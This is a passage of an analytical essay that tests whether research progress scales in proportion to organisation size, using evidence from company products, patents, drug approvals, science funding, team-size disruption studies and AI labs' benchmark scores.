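The rate at which companies add new products per existing product doesn't consistently rise or fall with size. A company with ten products therefore adds roughly ten times as many new ones as a company with one, as the model predicts.

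The model doesn't predict how unevenly new products arrive. In an average year, fewer than 5 per cent of companies create 76 per cent of the new products, and about three-quarters create none. Some companies go from one product to dozens. The cosmetics maker Laboratoire Science & Nature had a handful of products for decades, until it found a way to use mineral-rich seawater in skincare and expanded its range several-fold. Such bursts would almost never happen if products arrived independently and one at a time.

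Companies that have had a large burst of new products are no more likely than others to have a large one the next time they add products. This suggests that large bursts come more from luck than from lasting skill. A large company may therefore have been lucky just once, and size is a weaker sign of innovative ability in Berlingieri and colleagues' model than in Klette and Kortum's.

This is the best evidence outside AI for the proportional prediction, but new products are a loose measure of discovery. A company that starts making an ordinary shampoo counts as an innovator, even if a hundred others already make one. The test also compares a company's new products with its existing products, not with its research spending, so a company with ten times the products might be doing more or less than ten times the research.

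### Patents and research spending

Within an industry, companies' research spending is roughly proportional to their size. *Firm Size and R&D Intensity* (Cohen, Levin and Mowery, 1987) found that the size of a company and of its business units explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in research spending relative to size, while differences between industries explained nearly half.

But larger companies seem to get less for their money. Cohen and Klepper's *A Reprise of Size and R&D* (1996) summarises numerous studies that found that research spending rises with company size while research productivity falls. Clancy's *The Size of Firms and the Nature of Innovation* reviews evidence that includes a 1982 study by Bound and colleagues, in which companies with larger research programmes obtained fewer patents per dollar.

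Akcigit and Kerr examined 23,927 US companies that obtained at least one patent between 1982 and 1997. Average growth was 7.5 per cent a year, and they estimate that a company with ten times as many employees as another grows about 8 percentage points less a year. The pattern is no longer clear when they measure growth as the change in employment divided by the average of the two years' employment and include companies that close.

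Patents per employee also fall with company size, although employees include salespeople and factory workers as well as researchers. Patent quality falls only slightly. Akcigit and Kerr ranked the patents in each field and year by how often other companies' later patents cited them. About 10 per cent of an average company's patents are in the top tenth, and the share is only about 0.8 percentage points lower for a company ten times as large.

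They then fitted a model in which the discovery of new products can rise with company size to any degree. In the fitted model, a major innovation costs 25 per cent more for a company at the 90th percentile of size than for the median innovative company, which is only a moderate departure from the proportional prediction. They attribute the difference to what companies choose to work on rather than to ability. But their model assumes that every company has the same research opportunities, so it shows only that these choices could produce the pattern without any difference in ability.

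Part of the decline in patents per employee could also come from leaving out companies that didn't patent regularly. Akcigit and Kerr's main comparison includes only companies that filed a patent in every five-year period in which they operated. Suppose every 50 employees produce one patent in five years on average, whatever the size of their company. A company with 5 employees has only about a 10 per cent chance of filing a patent in that time. The small companies that do file one average 0.21 patents per employee, and the rest are excluded. A company with 5,000 employees averages 100 patents, or 0.02 per employee, and is almost never excluded. The small companies would look ten times as productive as the large ones, even though their employees were equally good.

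Akcigit and Kerr deal with this by applying the same rule to the simulated companies in their model. That protects the fitted model but doesn't correct the raw comparison. Their result hardly changed when they dropped the requirement that a company file a patent in every period, but each company still needed at least one patent to appear in the data.

### Why a large company might accept weaker returns

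Cohen and Klepper argue that falling research productivity can be a sign of a large company's advantage. A company that sells more can spread the cost of a finding over more sales, so it can profit from projects that a small company would be right to reject. Clancy's *Big firms have different incentives* gives the example of a process that cuts the cost of making each car by $1, which is worth $10,000 to a company that expects to sell ten thousand cars and $1 million to one that expects to sell a million.

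Luck alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a carmaker tries random designs for a part and keeps the best one, and the savings per car follow an exponential distribution. As we saw earlier, the *n*th trial then adds 1/*n* to the expected best result. Each improvement is worth ten times as much to a carmaker that sells ten times as many cars, so if a small carmaker finds it worth running 10 trials, the larger one will find it worth running 100.

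The larger carmaker spends ten times as much on research and gets a saving per car only 1.8 times as large, so its improvement per research dollar is less than a fifth of the smaller carmaker's. But it applies the saving to ten times as many cars, so it saves 1.8 times as much money per research dollar. The two companies are equally bad at choosing designs, and neither wastes money. A large AI lab with many paying users could have the same reason to pursue small improvements, and its lower hit rate would not be evidence of poor research taste.

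Cohen and Klepper's explanation also predicts that larger companies devote a larger share of their research to processes. A company can sell a new product to new customers, but it usually benefits from a better manufacturing process only through what it already makes. *Firm size and the nature of innovation within industries* (Cohen and Klepper, 1996) therefore argues that the returns to process research depend more on a company's current output than the returns to product research do. Akcigit and Kerr found a correlation of 0.22 between company size and the share of research spent on processes in US surveys from 1979 to 1989. Clancy points out that process improvements are harder to observe, so patent counts may miss much of what large companies discover.

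Research productivity may not fall with company size at all. ITIF (2016), a US think tank, reports estimates by Knott and Vieregger from a government survey covering 2008 to 2011, which asked about small improvements and better processes as well as new products. Companies with 10 per cent more revenue had 0.14 per cent higher research productivity. If the same relationship holds over a wider range, a company with ten times the revenue is only about 3 per cent more productive per research dollar, so research output is almost exactly proportional to research spending. The estimates also suggest that research grows somewhat more slowly than company size, since companies with 10 per cent more employees did only 7.2 per cent more research.

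Small companies also tend to under-report their research spending, according to *Relation of Firm Size to R&D Productivity* (Kim, Lee and Marschke, 2009). If a company spends $2 million on research and reports $1 million, it appears to get twice as many patents per dollar as it really does. Kim and colleagues therefore count inventors instead of dollars. In the drug and semiconductor industries, *Research Scientist Productivity and Firm Size* found that inventors were more productive at larger companies, even after adjusting for their experience, their education and the quality of their colleagues. But counting inventors creates a different bias if the data include only researchers with patents. Researchers whose projects all failed would then be missing, and a large company may have many of them.

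These measures differ because they divide by different things. Patents per dollar and per employee usually fall with size, patents per inventor may rise, and the broader survey finds hardly any change. According to *Reconciling the Firm Size and Innovation Puzzle*, nobody had fully validated any explanation of why large companies would keep increasing research spending if its returns kept shrinking.

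### Why drug discovery is a closer comparison

Drug companies test many compounds, nearly all of which fail, and trials in patients are expensive. By 2009, about 12 per cent of the drugs that entered clinical trials reached the market. Every approved drug is a separate success, and for years a patent stops rivals from copying it. The assumption that findings add up and stay with the company that made them is therefore more realistic for drugs than for AI methods.

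Even experienced companies can't easily tell which drugs will be valuable. They seldom develop a drug unless they expect its sales to exceed $1 billion a year, but only about 21 per cent of a sample of 329 drugs passed that mark. That share hadn't improved in 20 years, despite heavy spending on forecasts and expert reviews. Sales depend on prices and competitors as well as on how good a drug is, so this isn't a pure test of research taste.

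The US Food and Drug Administration approved 1,222 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. The most productive companies were Merck with 56, Lilly with 51 and Roche with 50. Each company's approvals came at a nearly constant average rate for decades, with random gaps between them, as in a Poisson process. At Merck's rate of 0.95 a year, a company would by chance alone get no approvals in 39 per cent of years and three or more in 7 per cent.

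This pattern describes when drugs arrive but doesn't explain why one company gets more of them than another. If one company spent ten times as much as another and averaged 0.9 drugs a year, compared with 0.3, both records could fit a Poisson process perfectly, even though ten times the spending brought only three times the drugs. Random arrivals within each company are therefore compatible with any relationship between size and output. In the actual data, companies that did much the same work had very different rates, which suggests lasting differences between them in size, skill or the diseases they chose.

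### More money without more drugs

From 1970, research spending by members of the US drug industry's main trade association grew by 12.3 per cent a year, and by 2008 it had risen more than tenfold after inflation. Yet the industry was getting about as many drugs approved each year as 50 years earlier. If every dollar had kept buying the same chance of success, approvals should have risen more than tenfold too.

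This doesn't rule out luck, because a dollar may buy fewer attempts than it used to. The cost per approved drug rose by about 13 per cent a year, but it would rise whether attempts became more expensive or less likely to succeed. Estimates of the share of drugs that survive clinical trials fell from 21.5 per cent in the early 2000s to 11.5 per cent by 2009. Taken at face value, that drop would explain a halving of productivity but leave most of the decline unexplained. Ideas may also have become harder to find, because a new drug usually has to be better than existing ones.

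Jack Scannell and colleagues argued in 2012 that the drug industry relies too heavily on automated screening of huge numbers of compounds. Screening happens long before a drug reaches patients. If success in a screen hardly predicts success in patients, screening ten times as many compounds mostly produces more candidates that fail in expensive trials. AI labs face the same problem when they test ideas on small models.

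Between 2001 and 2020, 16 large drug companies launched 251 new drugs, or 0.78 per company per year. Their average research spending grew by 6 per cent a year, and they spent an average of $6.16 billion on research for each new drug.

### Large and small drug companies

*R&D Costs, Innovative Output and Firm Size in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1995) surveyed 12 US-owned drug companies, divided them into three groups by their drug sales, and found that the cost per approved drug was lower at larger companies. The sample is small, and we can learn little about start-ups with no sales yet from grouping companies by sales.

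Henderson and Cockburn, in *Scale, Scope and Spillovers* (1996), examined why larger drug research efforts might do better. A larger company could share fixed costs among more projects, and a company with varied research programmes could use knowledge from one in another. Such companies were also better at using their own and other companies' discoveries. If these advantages are large enough, a drug company's output can rise more than in proportion to its size, even if nobody can predict which compound will work.

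Henderson and Cockburn also found that spillovers between companies may play a major role in raising research productivity, so a small company can benefit from being in a large industry. Much of the lasting difference between companies came from what they worked on, because a company's mix of research programmes changes slowly. A company working on easier diseases would therefore look more skilled than it was.

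Small companies do better in later figures. The 15 or so largest drug companies and their predecessors accounted for about three-quarters of new drugs until the early 1980s, but only about 35 per cent by 2008. Large companies were then spending about $50 billion a year on research, while about 4,300 biotechnology companies were spending about $28 billion. Small companies were producing 50 to 70 per cent of new drugs, depending on whether the estimate uses their long-run rates or the latest approvals. That is roughly two to four times as many drugs per dollar as large companies produced.

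This comparison is valuable because the $28 billion includes spending by companies that never got a drug approved. But drugs approved in 2008 came from research that began many years earlier, when each group's share of spending may have been different. Small companies may also have worked more on rare diseases, for which regulators sometimes allow faster approval. And large companies often pay for part of the research at smaller partners, which makes it hard to say whose money produced a drug.

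Approval counts may also credit the wrong company with a discovery, because each drug is counted under the company that obtained its approval. A large company can buy a promising drug late in its development and appear to have found it. The Medicine Maker's *A Dangerous Trend* reports that Pfizer rose from the middle ranks to hold more approvals than any other company mainly by buying companies that already had them. Treating Pfizer's total as the output of its own laboratories would greatly overestimate how much its size helped it discover drugs.

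### What happens when companies merge

Mergers seem to offer a direct test because they make a company larger almost immediately. In 30 mergers and acquisitions with at least ten years of approvals before and after, the companies' total expected output rose from 13.6 to 14.4 drugs a year. For the large companies, it fell from 12.0 to 11.8.

These figures either support or contradict the proportional prediction, depending on what the earlier totals include. If they include both partners in each deal, the merged companies produced as many drugs as the two had produced separately, as the prediction implies. If they include only the buyers, the buyers became much larger but produced hardly any more drugs, which is evidence against the benefits of size.

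Results from individual mergers are too noisy to settle the question. Of six mergers between large companies, output rose after three, by 44 per cent, and fell after three, by 36 per cent. A company that averages 0.8 drugs a year gets about eight in a decade, give or take three. Even if nothing about the company changes, its totals for two decades typically differ by about four drugs, or half the average. Changes of around 40 per cent are therefore to be expected from luck alone.

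A buyer may also choose to develop fewer drugs. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma examined more than 60,000 drug projects from over 8,000 companies, according to Axios' *Study says pharma mergers result in fewer new medicines* (2018). Companies were less likely to continue developing drugs they had acquired than those they had started themselves. The researchers estimated that 5 per cent more drugs would become available each year without what they called "killer acquisitions", in which a buyer shuts down a potential competitor's project. A large company that does this produces fewer drugs per dollar for a reason unrelated to how well it searches.

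Researchers have also measured the effects of mergers in different ways. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions on pharmaceutical innovation* (2025) lists earlier studies that used patents, research spending, newly started projects, progress through clinical trials and FDA approvals. If a merged company closed half its weak projects early, it would look worse when measured by number of projects but might look no different when measured by approvals.

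### The companies that never found a drug

Comparing Pfizer with a small company called Progenics shows how misleading individual successes can be. Pfizer spent $60 billion on research between 2000 and 2008 and obtained nine drug approvals, or one for every $6.7 billion. Progenics spent $400 million over the same period and had a drug approved in 2008. On these figures, Progenics looks about 17 times as productive.

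But people compare Progenics with Pfizer because Progenics succeeded. If 16 similar companies had each spent $400 million and found nothing, the 17 companies together would have spent $6.8 billion on one drug, slightly more than Pfizer spent per drug. Only 261 organisations had any drug approved between 1950 and 2008, while more than 4,300 companies were working on new drugs at the end of that period. Many of those companies were young and might still succeed, so we can't calculate a failure rate from these two numbers. But a list of approved drugs leaves out most of the companies that tried.

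## Team size and funding in science

Public research grants leave a more complete record than drug approvals, because funding agencies list everyone they pay, including people who find little. Researchers have used these lists, along with surveys of research groups, to measure how much more science larger grants and groups produce. Others have asked whether large teams produce a different kind of science from small ones. The prediction that larger labs progress proportionally faster concerns only the amount of progress, so a finding that small teams do more original work would not by itself contradict it.

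### What a larger grant buys

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, compared 374 university researchers who held grants from Canada's main funder of natural science. They added up each researcher's grant money over about four years, then counted the researcher's papers from 2003 to 2006 and the citations those papers had received by 2012. They assumed that output rises as a power of funding, so an exponent of 1 means that output is proportional to funding.

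| Exponent for | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations of the best-cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

A grant ten times as large was associated with about 2.5 times as many papers in biology and ecology, and 6.9 times as many in chemistry. None of the three exponents for citations differs significantly from 1. The exponents for the best-cited paper would probably be below 1 even if every dollar bought the same chance of success, because the best of many draws usually rises more slowly than the number of draws. The number of highly cited papers departs most clearly from proportional growth, with an exponent of 0.22, which means ten times the money brings only 1.7 times as many.

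Fortin and Currie also compared one researcher who has twice the average grant with two who have average grants. They estimated that the better-funded researcher's best paper would get 14 per cent fewer citations than the pair's best paper. If doubling a grant doubled a researcher's chances at a highly cited paper and luck decided the rest, the two sides would tie, so the shortfall is small on this measure.

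Part of the shortfall may come from resources that the grant figures leave out. Suppose every researcher has another $50,000 a year, in other funding or paid time, and output is proportional to the total. Doubling a grant from $20,000 to $40,000 then raises the total from $70,000 to $90,000, so output rises by only 29 per cent. Measured against the grant alone, that is an exponent of about 0.36. Fortin and Currie argue that other funding would change their conclusions only if it went mainly to people with small grants, but in this example everyone gets the same amount and the measured exponent still falls below 1.

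Their data give some support to this explanation. When they left out biologists with grants below about $25,000 a year, the exponent for papers rose from 0.40 to 0.98, which is almost exactly proportional. But they chose that cut-off by eye and had too little data to confirm that the slope changes there. Researchers who also held a grant from Canada's health research agency, often a much larger one, did no better than those who didn't, which is evidence against the explanation.

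Funding explained at most 28 per cent of the differences between researchers. People whose grants grew between the first four years and the next four didn't publish more as a result, and the best predictor of a researcher's later output was their earlier output. This fits the lasting differences between scientists described earlier. Some of the link between money and papers may therefore exist because agencies give larger grants to people who already publish a lot.

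### Adding people to a group

Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, measured group size by headcount. They emailed 2,849 biologists who led research groups at British universities and used the replies of 398 who had been in the same place for five years. The average group had 7.3 people, including its leader, and had published 22 papers in that time.

The exponent was 0.57, so a group ten times as large published about 3.7 times as many papers. The papers weren't worse, since citations per paper rose very slightly with group size. This looks like a strong case of diminishing returns, but a straight line fits the data as well as a curve does:

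papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the leader)

By this formula, a group of a leader and three other members would publish about 16 papers, and a group of a leader and thirty others would publish about 67. The thirtieth member adds as much as the first. Output per person falls as groups grow only because each group has just one leader, who accounts for as many papers as five other members. Cook and colleagues found no sign that people in larger groups hindered one another.

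The comparison could hide some crowding. If better scientists attract more students and funding, their groups would be larger and more productive per person, which would offset any time lost to coordination. A leader also costs more than a student. If each additional member costs a fifth as much as the leader, papers rise in proportion to spending, but Cook and colleagues doubt that the cost gap is that wide in Britain.

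### How the disruption index works

Counting papers gives a new theory and a small refinement equal weight. The disruption index is meant to distinguish them by looking at what later authors cite. A paper seems to have replaced the earlier work it drew on if later authors cite it without that work, and to have developed that work if they cite both.

Suppose a paper cites two earlier ones. Ten later papers cite either it or one of its references. Five cite only the paper itself, two cite it together with a reference, and three cite a reference but not the paper. To get the index, subtract the two from the five and divide by all ten, which gives 0.3. In symbols:

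*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

Here *F* is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper. The index is 1 if all the later papers count toward *F* and −1 if they all count toward *B*.

Important papers can have low scores. In 1995, a team led by Wolfgang Ketterle made a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of very cold matter, from sodium atoms, and the work won him a Nobel Prize. Another group had just made one from rubidium. Later authors nearly always cite the sodium paper along with its predecessors, so it scores −0.55.

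### Small teams and new directions

In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) applied the index to more than 50 million articles, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. The version that *Nature* published in 2019, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covers more than 65 million.

"Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology" ranked works by disruption and found that the average rank fell steadily as teams grew. Between one member and fifty, it fell by 70 per cent for articles, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5 per cent for citations, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the top 5 per cent for disruption. Ten-person teams were 50 per cent more likely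 to write a highly cited paper, but very unlikely to write a highly disruptive one. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to attract attention.

Some of this effect arises because certain kinds of research need large teams. To allow for that, Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, and about two-thirds of the effect remained. But the effect on the index itself is tiny. Each additional author lowered a scientist's score by about 0.00018, so adding ten people would lower it by about 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. The effect looks large in the rankings because most papers score close to zero, so a small change in score moves a paper past many others.

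Two details limit how far the study applies to AI. Computer science and engineering were the only consistent exceptions to the pattern, perhaps because the data covered journals, while researchers in those fields publish much of their work at conferences. And small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams, so small size alone may not make a team disruptive. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may prefer cautious proposals, or that a team may feel bound to the plan it was funded for.

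The study also doesn't measure discoveries per person. Ten people who each write a paper alone have ten chances at a highly cited one, while a ten-person team that writes one paper has a single chance, 50 per cent higher than each of theirs. But people in large teams often work on many papers at once, so we can't calculate output per person from the success rate per paper.

### The dispute over the index

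A paper's score can change with the references it lists, even if the discovery is the same. Suppose the paper in the example above had also cited a third, popular paper. Of the five later papers that had counted as citing only the focal paper, one also cites this popular paper, as do ten papers on unrelated subjects. Now four papers cite only the focal paper, three cite both it and a reference, and thirteen cite only a reference. The score falls from 0.3 to 0.05. Larger teams tend to cite more references, so they could score lower for this reason alone.

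Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, analysed 7.8 million articles and found that disruption rose with team size after adjusting for the number of references and citations. The difference between 2 and 25 authors was only 0.09 standard deviations, which they regard as noise. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that this analysis counted only the first five years of citations, too few for small teams' work to be recognised. They reproduced the positive result over short periods, but when they counted ten or more years of citations, larger teams were again less disruptive.

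In October 2026, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) reopened the argument about team size and disruption. Huang and Xie analysed 47 million papers and found that the disruption index falls steeply as a paper's reference list grows to about 30 items, then levels off near zero. About 85 per cent of this fall remained when they shuffled the citations at random, which removes any information about real disruption. This suggests that most of the fall is mechanical.

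They then deleted references at random from papers by larger teams until every team size had the same spread of reference counts as solo-authored papers. When they recalculated the index, larger teams scored as more disruptive, whether the index covered two years of citations or thirty.

This reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. A solo author who lists ten references probably includes the closest predecessors. If a team lists forty and a computer keeps ten at random, each close predecessor has a one in four chance of being kept. Later papers that cite both the team's paper and a deleted predecessor may then count as having ignored earlier work, which makes the team's paper look more disruptive. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deleting references changes which predecessors remain, and they present the exercise as a diagnosis of the index, not proof of cause and effect.

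The second test uses a new measure that scores a paper against one reference at a time, using the same formula, and averages the results, so a longer reference list doesn't automatically add to the denominator. The average score rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

Huang and Xie tested whether the new measure gave high scores to papers that experts had singled out, such as those that won Nobel Prizes. They calculated the chance that a recognised paper scores above a randomly chosen ordinary one, which would be 50 per cent if the measure were no better than guessing. Across six collections of recognised papers, the chance was 94 to 98 per cent with the new measure and 26 to 79 per cent with the original index.

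*Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) replied that the new measure rates almost everything important as disruptive. Ketterle's sodium paper scores +0.61 on it, compared with −0.55 on the original index. Of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers, 107 had negative scores on the original index, and 106 of those became positive on the new one. Prize-winning papers are unusually common at both ends of the original scale. When Lin and colleagues ignored the sign and used only the distance from zero, the original index picked out Nobel papers 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent with the sign and 97 per cent for the new measure. Much of the new measure's advantage may therefore come from measuring importance rather than disruption.

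The new measure is flawed because its average gives a forgotten reference as much weight as a famous one. Suppose ten later papers cite a paper and eight of them also cite its famous predecessor, while ten others cite only the predecessor. The paper's original score is (2 − 8)/20, or −0.3. If the paper also cites three obscure works that no other paper cites, it scores 1 against each of them, so the new measure averages −0.3 with three 1s and gives about +0.68.

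Lin and colleagues show that a reference can't produce a negative score unless it has more than half as many citations as the paper that cites it. A heavily cited paper will therefore tend to score well on the new measure regardless of its effect on earlier ideas. Since larger teams' papers get more citations on average, the rise from 0.19 to 0.25 could partly reflect popularity. Comparing papers with equal numbers of citations would test this. Both sides acknowledge that papers with longer reference lists also tend to score higher on the new measure, so it has its own bias, which may favour large teams.

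Lin and colleagues compared papers with the same number of references, using 9.4 million journal articles. Among papers with 20, 30 or 40 references, those by several authors were more likely than solo papers to fall in the most developmental 5 per cent, especially those with ten or more authors. This is a fairer comparison than deleting references. But it covers only the most developmental papers, and large teams could produce more of these without being less disruptive on average.

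The two sides also disagree about whether the original index falls as reference lists grow. Huang and Xie report a sharp fall at every team size, while Lin and colleagues report no consistent trend when team size is held constant. They used different selections of papers from the same database, so running both analyses on one selection should show who is right. Settling the harder disagreement, about which measure captures disruption, would require examples that experts have classified as disruptive or developmental, not just as important.

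Evidence from other measures is also mixed. *Small Teams Propel Fresh Ideas in Science and Technology* (Lin and Wu, 2023) looked for the first paper with a given scientific concept in its title. Among 88 million papers, those with two authors were most likely to introduce a concept, and the chance fell as teams grew, but the overall correlation with team size was only −0.002. Huang and Xie found that Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same field and decade. If team size affects how original a paper is, the effect is probably small, and its direction is uncertain.

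Huang and Xie left out papers that nobody had cited, as Wu and colleagues did in their main comparison. By Huang and Xie's count, that excludes 39 per cent of solo papers but only 14.5 per cent of papers with ten or more authors. The comparison therefore leaves out more of the small teams' failures, as with the drug companies that never found a drug.

### Teams inside organisations

The number of authors on a paper doesn't measure the size of an organisation, since three authors may work for a company of thousands and thirty may come from ten universities. If small teams are better at opening new directions, a lab of 1,000 people can get that benefit by dividing into 200 teams of five, ten times as many as a lab of 100 could form. Patel described pre-training teams of 20 to 30 people, which suggests that some large AI companies already give important work to fairly small groups.

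The formula from Cook and colleagues gives about 61 papers in five years for one group of 28 people, and about 86 for four groups of seven. Dividing the group would therefore raise output by 40 per cent, provided that the organisation could find three more leaders as good as the first. An organisation that grew by adding groups of the same size, with equally good leaders, would increase its output in exact proportion to its headcount, even though each group has diminishing returns.

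James Evans, one of the researchers behind the original finding about small teams, similarly advised funders in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* to act like venture capitalists and back many "smaller and largely disconnected efforts", because most will fail. A large lab can fund more such efforts than a small one, but it may struggle to keep them disconnected if they share managers and computers. Some research needs a large team, and a lab that takes on more of it will have larger teams on average. A disadvantage of large teams would then reduce the lab's output through its choice of projects.

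Studies of whole universities or research institutes find increasing returns to size more often than studies of teams do. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviewed 51 papers, 42 of which reached either a single overall conclusion about returns to size or none. Of those 42, 12 examined research teams, with three finding increasing returns, three constant and three diminishing. Of the 13 that examined universities or research institutes, nine found increasing returns and three diminishing.

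Lepori, Geuna and Mira found that publications and citations rise more than proportionally with a university's revenue in both the United States and Europe (*Scientific output scales with resources. A comparison of US and European universities*, 2019). Van Raan found that citations also rise more than proportionally with the number of papers a university publishes (*Universities Scale Like Cities*, 2013).

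Neither result shows that making a university larger would make its researchers more productive. Rich universities can hire researchers with better records, and van Raan found that a university's mix of fields affects its citations. Revenue also pays for teaching. If a small university spends a fifth of its revenue on research and one with ten times the revenue spends two-fifths, the richer one has twenty times the research budget. It would then publish twenty times as many papers even if each research dollar produced the same number of papers at both.

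## What the record of AI labs shows

AI labs rarely reveal how many experiments they run or how many succeed, so outsiders have to judge their progress by the models they release. To test the proportional prediction, we first need to know what it implies about those models.

If two labs start level, progress in proportion to the number of experiments they run, and learn nothing from each other, a lab that runs a tenth as many experiments falls steadily further behind. After a year, it has only reached the point the larger lab reached in five weeks, so it is almost 11 months behind, and the lag grows by almost 11 months every year. If the lag stays constant instead, either the labs progress at the same speed or the smaller one is copying.

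Labs also improve their models by training them with more compute, which takes money but no discoveries. If half of the large lab's progress comes from bigger training runs, and the small lab's runs grow by the same percentage each year, the lag grows by about 5 months a year. If discoveries account for 15 per cent of the large lab's progress, the lag grows by less than 2 months a year, which would be hard to detect.

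### Nine labs compared

Epoch AI combines results from over 50 benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives scores for a strong model from each of nine labs at two dates. Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek are Chinese. Training compute is the estimated number of arithmetic operations used to train one of the lab's models. The figures for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max are speculative.

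| Lab | Training compute | By September 2025 | By June 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5) | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 161.3 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 11.3 |
| Anthropic | 3.3 × 10^25 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 146.9 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 161.0 (Claude Fable 5) | 14.2 |
| Google DeepMind | no estimate | 146.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 155.1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 8.9 |
| Meta | 2.2 × 10^24 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 133.0 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 154.6 (Muse Spark) | 21.5 |
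| Alibaba | 1.5 × 10^25 (Qwen3-Max) | 145.0 (Qwen3-235B) | 153.2 (Qwen3.7-Max) | 8.2 |
| Zhipu | 4.4 × 10^24 (GLM-4.7) | 141.0 (GLM-4.6) | 152.7 (GLM-5.2) | 11.8 |
| Moonshot | 5.8 × 10^24 (Kimi K2.5) | 141.0 (Kimi K2) | 151.4 (Kimi K2.6) | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10^24 (V4-Pro) | 144.9 (V3.2-Exp) | 149.7 (V4-Pro) | 4.8 |
| xAI | 5.0 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 147.1 (Grok 4) | 148.9 (Grok 4.3 Beta) | 1.8 |

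Figures for spending are less complete. An estimate Patel quoted to Sutskever put OpenAI's spending on experiments at $5–6 billion a year, and Meta had promised to invest $72 billion in AI in 2025. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Total headcounts wouldn't help much, because they include sales and support staff.

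Anthropic and Zhipu are the best comparison because we know their compute differed by more than a factor of ten. Anthropic's score rose by 14.2 points and Zhipu's by 11.8. If half of Anthropic's rise had come from discoveries, a lab with a tenth of the experiments and no access to anyone else's findings should have risen by about 8 points. If discoveries had contributed only 15 per cent, it should have risen by about 12, very close to Zhipu's actual rise. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against the version of the proportional prediction that assumes no copying only if discoveries contributed a large share of the progress. Zhipu's real rise may also have been much larger or smaller than 11.8 points, because the range for its GLM-4.6 score is 132.5 to 147.5.

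### Why the lead changes so often

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI reports that 17 models then took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. If one lab progressed several times as fast as all the others, they should not have been able to overtake it repeatedly.

The 17 changes in the lead overstate how often labs overtook one another. In at least three, one OpenAI model replaced another, and the count includes any rise in the top score, however small. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 by half a point, which is far less than the uncertainty.

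Lead changes also depend on when labs release their models. Suppose lab A is always two months ahead of lab B, and each releases a model every five months, midway between the other's releases. When B releases a model, A's newest one is two and a half months old, so B has the best released model until A's next release. Frequent lead changes therefore show that the leading labs are within a few months of one another, but one lab could still be consistently ahead.

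OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all large labs, have each led the index. If they run similar numbers of experiments, these changes in the lead are consistent with the proportional prediction. A much smaller lab taking the lead would be stronger evidence against it, but Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to its latest count was American, so none of the smaller Chinese labs led in that period.

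### Two rich labs that fell behind

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, it used about 7.6 times as much training compute as GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later. Grok 4 scored 147.1 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. In December, DeepSeek's V3.2 came within half a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the training compute. Epoch AI says that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

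A lab that puts its machines into one very large training run has fewer left for experiments, so Grok 4 may reflect how xAI divided its compute rather than how well it searched. xAI was also founded in 2023, eight years after OpenAI, and had less accumulated knowledge to build on. But it didn't catch up quickly afterwards. Grok 4.3 Beta, released in April 2026, was about nine points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, then the leading model.

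Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, used about half as much training compute as DeepSeek's R1 and scored 14 points lower than OpenAI's o3, which came out the same month. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark was only about three points behind the leader. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a separate index, ranked Meta third among labs on 4 September 2026, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

Meta was very large throughout, so its size can't explain both its weak result in 2025 and its recovery. In between, it hired many researchers at very high pay and reorganised its AI unit. The new staff may have had better research taste, or they may have known what worked at their previous employers. If they brought that knowledge, Meta's progress came partly from other labs' experiments, which would help explain why its score rose about twice as much in a year as the frontier did.

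### How far behind the followers are

Most of the labs with less compute publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. From January 2023 to October 2025, the best of these lagged the best closed models by an average of three months, and Epoch AI put the gap at about 7 points. From January to May 2026, according to Epoch AI, the lag averaged four months and the gap averaged 8 points.

The midpoints of these two periods are about 21 months apart. With a tenth as many experiments and no copying, open labs should have fallen a further 19 months behind in that time if all progress came from discoveries, 9 or 10 months if half did, and about 3 months if 15 per cent did. The lag grew by about one month.

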